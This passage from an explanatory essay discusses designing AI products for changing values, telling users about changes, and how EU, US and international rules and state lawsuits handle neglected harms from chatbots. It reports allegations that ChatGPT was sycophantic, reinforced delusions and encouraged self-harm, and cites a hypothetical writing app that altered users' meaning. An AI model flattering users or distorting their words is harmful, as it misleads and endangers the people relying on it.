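Even a successful repair serves the values that people have now. Car designers at first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, and only gradually gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, recommend three ways to prepare for such shifts:

- *Adaptability*: people can alter the system itself. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, apply this to chatbots. They recommend methods that developers can adjust quickly, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and controls that act while the model is writing its answer.
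- *Flexibility in use*: the system stays the same, but people can use it in different ways. A thermostat with a manual control still suits someone who starts to care more about saving energy.
- *Value robustness*: the design remains good enough if people rank or interpret the relevant values differently.

When a system is easy to change, its developer can make it worse as easily as better. For example, users lost GPT‑4o overnight from a product that was very easy to change. The developer also has to rerun the tests after every change.

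Dinan and colleagues cite research showing that people may disengage when they have too many options, and suggest that chatbot users could give up on settings they care about. The writing app probably needs two clearly labelled buttons, "Correct" and "Rewrite", more than it needs twenty sliders.

Value robustness usually means accepting a design that is not the best for today's users. Suppose an app that rewrites text automatically scores 9 out of 10 if users care most about speed, but 3 if they care most about either keeping their voice or accuracy. An app that asks them to approve each change scores 6, 8 and 7 in the same three cases. Van Der Weij and colleagues would choose the app that asks for approval because its average score is higher (7 against 5), even though users who care most about speed would be worse off.

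The rule does not always produce a robust design. A design that scored 10, 10 and 2 under three sets of priorities would average above 7, but would fail badly if people's priorities shifted to the third set. Requiring a minimum score for each set would fit the aim of "good enough" better. The designer also has to guess which priorities to include, and may leave out the ones that cause trouble later.

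The three strategies can also conflict. Designers sometimes make a system more reliable by reducing the ways people can alter or use it, which makes it harder to respond when values change. Van Der Weij and colleagues give examples but don't compare products built with and without these strategies, so it is unclear how much each one helps. They accept that designers can't foresee every change, and recommend small trials before launch, followed by monitoring and redesign for as long as the product is in use.

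### What users should be told

Users need to know what changed, why, what may now work less well, and how to object. The notice should be fairly short. Dinan and colleagues cite a study of privacy notices in which those of intermediate length informed people best, and warn that users may skip a very thorough list of caveats. The writing app's company could put the essentials on the screen and link to the test results:

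"The app now corrects mistakes without rewriting your sentences. It may leave some awkward phrasing. You can choose Rewrite if you want bigger changes, and you can tell us if a correction alters your meaning."

People who complained should get a direct reply, since many will otherwise assume nobody read their complaints. Dinan and colleagues recommend that developers explain how users can appeal and how their feedback leads to changes in the model.

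The company should tell everyone who used the earlier version for legal documents that it sometimes changed their meaning, and help them compare the result with what they originally wrote. Someone may already have submitted an asylum statement without noticing that the app had weakened it, and a notice about the new version would not help them.

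## What do laws and standards require?

A company could often ignore every complaint about a neglected value without breaking any law. Some laws require monitoring after release, and several voluntary standards recommend asking users for feedback. But most of these rules cover checking known requirements or reporting serious harm, and few require anyone to look for values that nobody has listed.

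Suppose people consult a chatbot about meals, messages and job offers. It breaks no rule and its answers are accurate and polite, but after a year many users say they no longer trust their own judgement.

| Instrument | Who should follow it | Does it bind them? | Must they look for unlisted values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, but probably not in practice before December 2027 | Only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
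| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most advanced models | No, though it supports duties that do | Only for risks on a very large scale |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Any organisation | No | It recommends tracking unanticipated risks |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | US federal agencies | Yes, as issued | Not explicitly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that adopt it | Only through certification or a contract | Not explicitly |
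| IEEE 7000 (2021) | Organisations that adopt it | Only if they commit to it | Yes, mainly during design |

### The EU's monitoring duty

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern *high-risk* systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of these systems must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Each provider also needs a written monitoring plan.

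User complaints could be part of this data. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the Act's definitions, describes monitoring as collecting and reviewing "experience gained from the use of AI systems". But Article 72 gives monitoring the narrower purpose of checking that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider specifies. A provider that never intended its system to support independent judgement could therefore measure performance thoroughly without learning whether the system does so.

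Article 72 mentions data from *deployers*, meaning organisations or people who use a system in their work. Someone who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer. Providers may collect data from "other sources", which could include private users, but the article doesn't require providers to ask them.

The Act's rules on risk management come closest to requiring providers to search for problems they did not identify at the start. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must use their monitoring data to evaluate "other risks possibly arising". This duty covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that better design or information could reasonably reduce.

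It is arguable whether a loss of confidence in one's own judgement is a risk of this kind. A 2026 amendment to the Act, discussed below, gives some support for counting it as one. Lawmakers listed "personal autonomy" among the fundamental rights at stake when they explained a new ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. But a regulator could reasonably reply that sexual abuse is very different from too much advice.

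Article 9 probably would not apply to the test chatbot, because general conversation is not a listed high-risk use. If the company sold the same chatbot to schools to assess pupils and steer their learning, it probably would be high-risk, and Article 9 would give the company a reason to investigate. Because the duty depends on the product's purpose, two groups of users could suffer the same effect and only one would have this protection.

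### Reporting serious incidents

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report *serious incidents* to the authorities. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

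The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets three deadlines, counted from when the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

- *Two days* for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several countries.
- *Ten days* for a death.
- *Fifteen days* for other serious incidents.

These are upper limits. Providers must report sooner if they establish that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and they can send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. They may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause until they have told the authorities. Engineers who want to experiment with a faulty model should therefore keep an unaltered copy.

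The test chatbot would not trigger a report even if it were high-risk. Its users lost confidence gradually, so no incident occurred on a particular day, and no single user has suffered serious harm. Incident reporting works well for the altered asylum statement, where one case is enough to show the danger, but badly for a small harm to a very large number of people.

### When the duties start

The Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which lawmakers said had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

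The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III of the Act, but the monitoring and reporting duties are in Chapter IX (Articles 72 and 73). The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not change, except for provisions with their own dates. Formally, then, the monitoring and reporting duties have applied since August 2026.

Articles 72 and 73 probably don't bind anyone in practice yet, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor. Under the Omnibus, the Act will also cover high-risk systems placed on the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly after that date. A hiring tool launched in December 2026 could therefore avoid the monitoring duty for as long as its design stays much the same. Systems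 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus doesn't specify how these changes affect Articles 72 and 73, so a court could interpret the two articles differently.

Before the Omnibus, the Commission had the power to impose a standard template for providers' monitoring plans. It will now instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The European Parliament and Council argued that this would let providers design monitoring to suit their own organisation. A compulsory template would have made results easier to compare, but it could also have become another fixed list. Without one, providers are free to ask open questions, though careless providers may ask very few.

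### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks specific to such models that could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. Article 55 of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires them to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

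The EU's code of practice describes one way to meet these obligations. The European Commission calls it a voluntary tool and says its safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. Following the code does not prove that a company has complied with the Act.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to monitoring their models continuously after release. They must use what they learn, including information about serious incidents and near misses, when they list the risks a model might pose. If the findings are worrying, they must assess the model more broadly or in more depth. They must also review their whole approach to safety at least once a year.

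This is more open-ended than checking a fixed set of requirements, because signatories have to identify risks beyond those the code specifies. One specified risk, harmful manipulation, is close to the test case, but a chatbot can weaken people's confidence without manipulating them. A signatory whose monitoring revealed this effect should at least consider whether it is systemic, which it might be if the chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. But the signatory makes that judgement itself, and could reasonably decide that the effect is too mild to qualify or has little to do with the model's advanced capabilities.

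The chapter also applies to models rather than to the products built on them. Signatories should take foreseeable products into account, but a feature such as a daily reminder to consult the chatbot could increase dependence without any change to the model. Samwald and colleagues encourage companies to involve affected people and civil society in understanding a model's effects. The measures include examples of how to do this, such as collecting user feedback, holding regular discussions with affected groups, and surveying people about how models affect them, but a signatory can choose other methods.

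### American rules and international standards

The US has no equivalent of the AI Act, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, covers feedback more directly than the Act does. Its Measure 3.3 recommends that organisations give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions, and that they use this feedback when evaluating the system. Manage 4.1 recommends a monitoring plan that includes ways to collect and assess users' input, override the system and respond to incidents. Measure 3.1 recommends tracking unanticipated risks as well as known ones.

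A company that followed all three would have a good chance of discovering what the test chatbot was doing to its users. But the framework is voluntary, so companies can adopt only the parts they like. They also still need practical methods for monitoring, as participants in NIST's workshops pointed out.

Federal agencies have firmer obligations. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards, including ongoing monitoring, human review and appeals for people affected by a decision, and consultation with users and the public where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless it has a waiver.

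An appeal helps someone who has lost a benefit because of an AI system's mistake, but users of the test chatbot have no decision to appeal. In addition, the memorandum applies to agencies' own use of AI, not to companies that sell chatbots to the public.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation must identify the people with an interest in its systems and what they need, assess the systems' effects on individuals and society, and correct problems. One of the standard's controls is a way for outsiders to report adverse effects, though an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. An outside auditor can certify that the management system meets the standard. Certification doesn't show that a chatbot treats people well, because a company could handle complaints in an orderly way and still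 decide every time that users' independence doesn't matter.

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an engineering association, is the only one of these instruments built around discovering values. The design team studies where people will use a system, asks the people affected which values are at stake, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. The standard doesn't restrict the team to a fixed list of values. If the chatbot's developers had followed it, someone might well have raised independence as a value before they built the chatbot.

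But IEEE 7000 mainly covers design, and users of the test chatbot lost their confidence only after a year. The chatbot's developers would have to repeat the exercise with evidence from real use. Combining IEEE 7000 with the monitoring in NIST's framework would cover both design and use, although no law described here requires a chatbot company to do this.

### When complaints arrive through the courts

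Users who get nowhere with a company can complain to a regulator. In the EU, the Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office responsible for most products in which the same company makes the model and the system built on it, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office can act on complaints, demand information and impose fines, but only to enforce the AI Act, which the test chatbot has not broken.

American states have turned to consumer protection law. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to demand better safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the letter referred to at least six deaths.

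Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own state court without waiting for federal AI rules, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, point out. Their main allegations are:

- *Misleading claims*: OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without properly disclosing the risks, and misled users about its safety testing.
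- *Harmful answers*: ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions, and encouraged people to harm themselves or others.
- *Harmful design*: OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).
- *Children's data*: OpenAI collected minors' personal information without adequate safeguards.

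The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT operates, especially with young users. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that no system is perfect, and the company offered to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry. In August it had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, the states argue that this doesn't prove the chatbot is now safe enough. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

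Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the complaints accuse ChatGPT of undermining critical thinking, an allegation very close to the test case. Consumer law could apply to a chatbot that breaks no AI rule, because a claim of deception depends on what the company told its customers. If the test chatbot's developer advertised it as a way to "think better" while the developer's own surveys showed users losing confidence in their judgement, a state could argue that the advert was misleading. That argument would be much weaker if the company had made no such promise.

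Lawsuits can force a company to respond to complaints it would rather ignore, but they are slow and tend to follow the most serious harm. The eight suits came about 18 months after the sycophantic GPT‑4o update and mainly concern children, suicide and violence. A general loss of confidence among adults would be much harder to prove and less likely to interest a prosecutor.

They may also discourage companies from investigating. The states argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the risks, and a company's own records are an obvious place to look for evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to ask users questions whose answers could be embarrassing. To reduce this fear, the EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also warns that information about an incident's causes may be lost or overwritten if companies only start keeping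 records afterwards.

### Should companies have to collect and publish feedback?

The main argument for a stronger duty is that companies now choose which evidence outsiders see. OpenAI reported that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users, but not how common it had been. YouTube never disclosed whether users' reports of regretted videos had led it to change its algorithm. If large developers had to publish what users complained about and what they did in response, researchers could compare products and notice a concern that several companies had dismissed separately.

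A second argument is that voluntary collection works least well where companies would least welcome the findings. For example, a company that earns more when people depend on its chatbot has little reason to ask whether they depend on it too much.

Cost is a serious objection, particularly for small companies, and the EU has just postponed its own rules partly because compliance was expensive. But the cost depends on what the law requires. If a comment takes two minutes to read, 100,000 comments would take more than 3,300 hours, while a random sample of 500 would take about 17. Most companies could read 500 a month, and within six months they would probably find even a concern raised in one comment in 1,000.

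Privacy is harder to protect. Companies could publish totals and summaries instead of the original complaints. But they would have to leave out very small groups, which would hide some of the rare concerns the duty was meant to reveal. Allowing independent researchers to examine the originals under strict conditions would be a reasonable compromise.

Checking whether a system treats some groups worse may require especially sensitive data, such as data about users' health or ethnicity. The Omnibus now allows providers of any AI system to process such data to detect and correct certain serious biases. They can do this only if other data would not work, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The European Parliament and Council specified that this permission doesn't oblige providers of systems outside the high-risk category to look for bias. A law that required them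 to do so would have to justify collecting sensitive data about people who may never have complained.

The box-ticking objection is the strongest, because a badly designed duty could make feedback less informative. Suppose one company receives 500 complaints per million conversations, and another hides its feedback form and receives 50. If both had to publish only these rates, the second would look ten times better. Standard categories would create another problem, since companies would count complaints about accuracy and privacy every quarter and put everything else under "other".

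A narrower duty could avoid much of this. Large providers would ask a random sample of users an open question, such as how the product had affected them, and include people who had stopped using it. They would publish their method, any new concerns since the last report, and why they did or did not act on each. Users of the test chatbot could then mention their loss of confidence even if nobody at the company had thought of it.

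Publication might still change little, as seems to have happened with the American database of complaints about banks. A regulator would need the power to question a company's reasons, and even then it would have to decide how much independence a chatbot should give its users.
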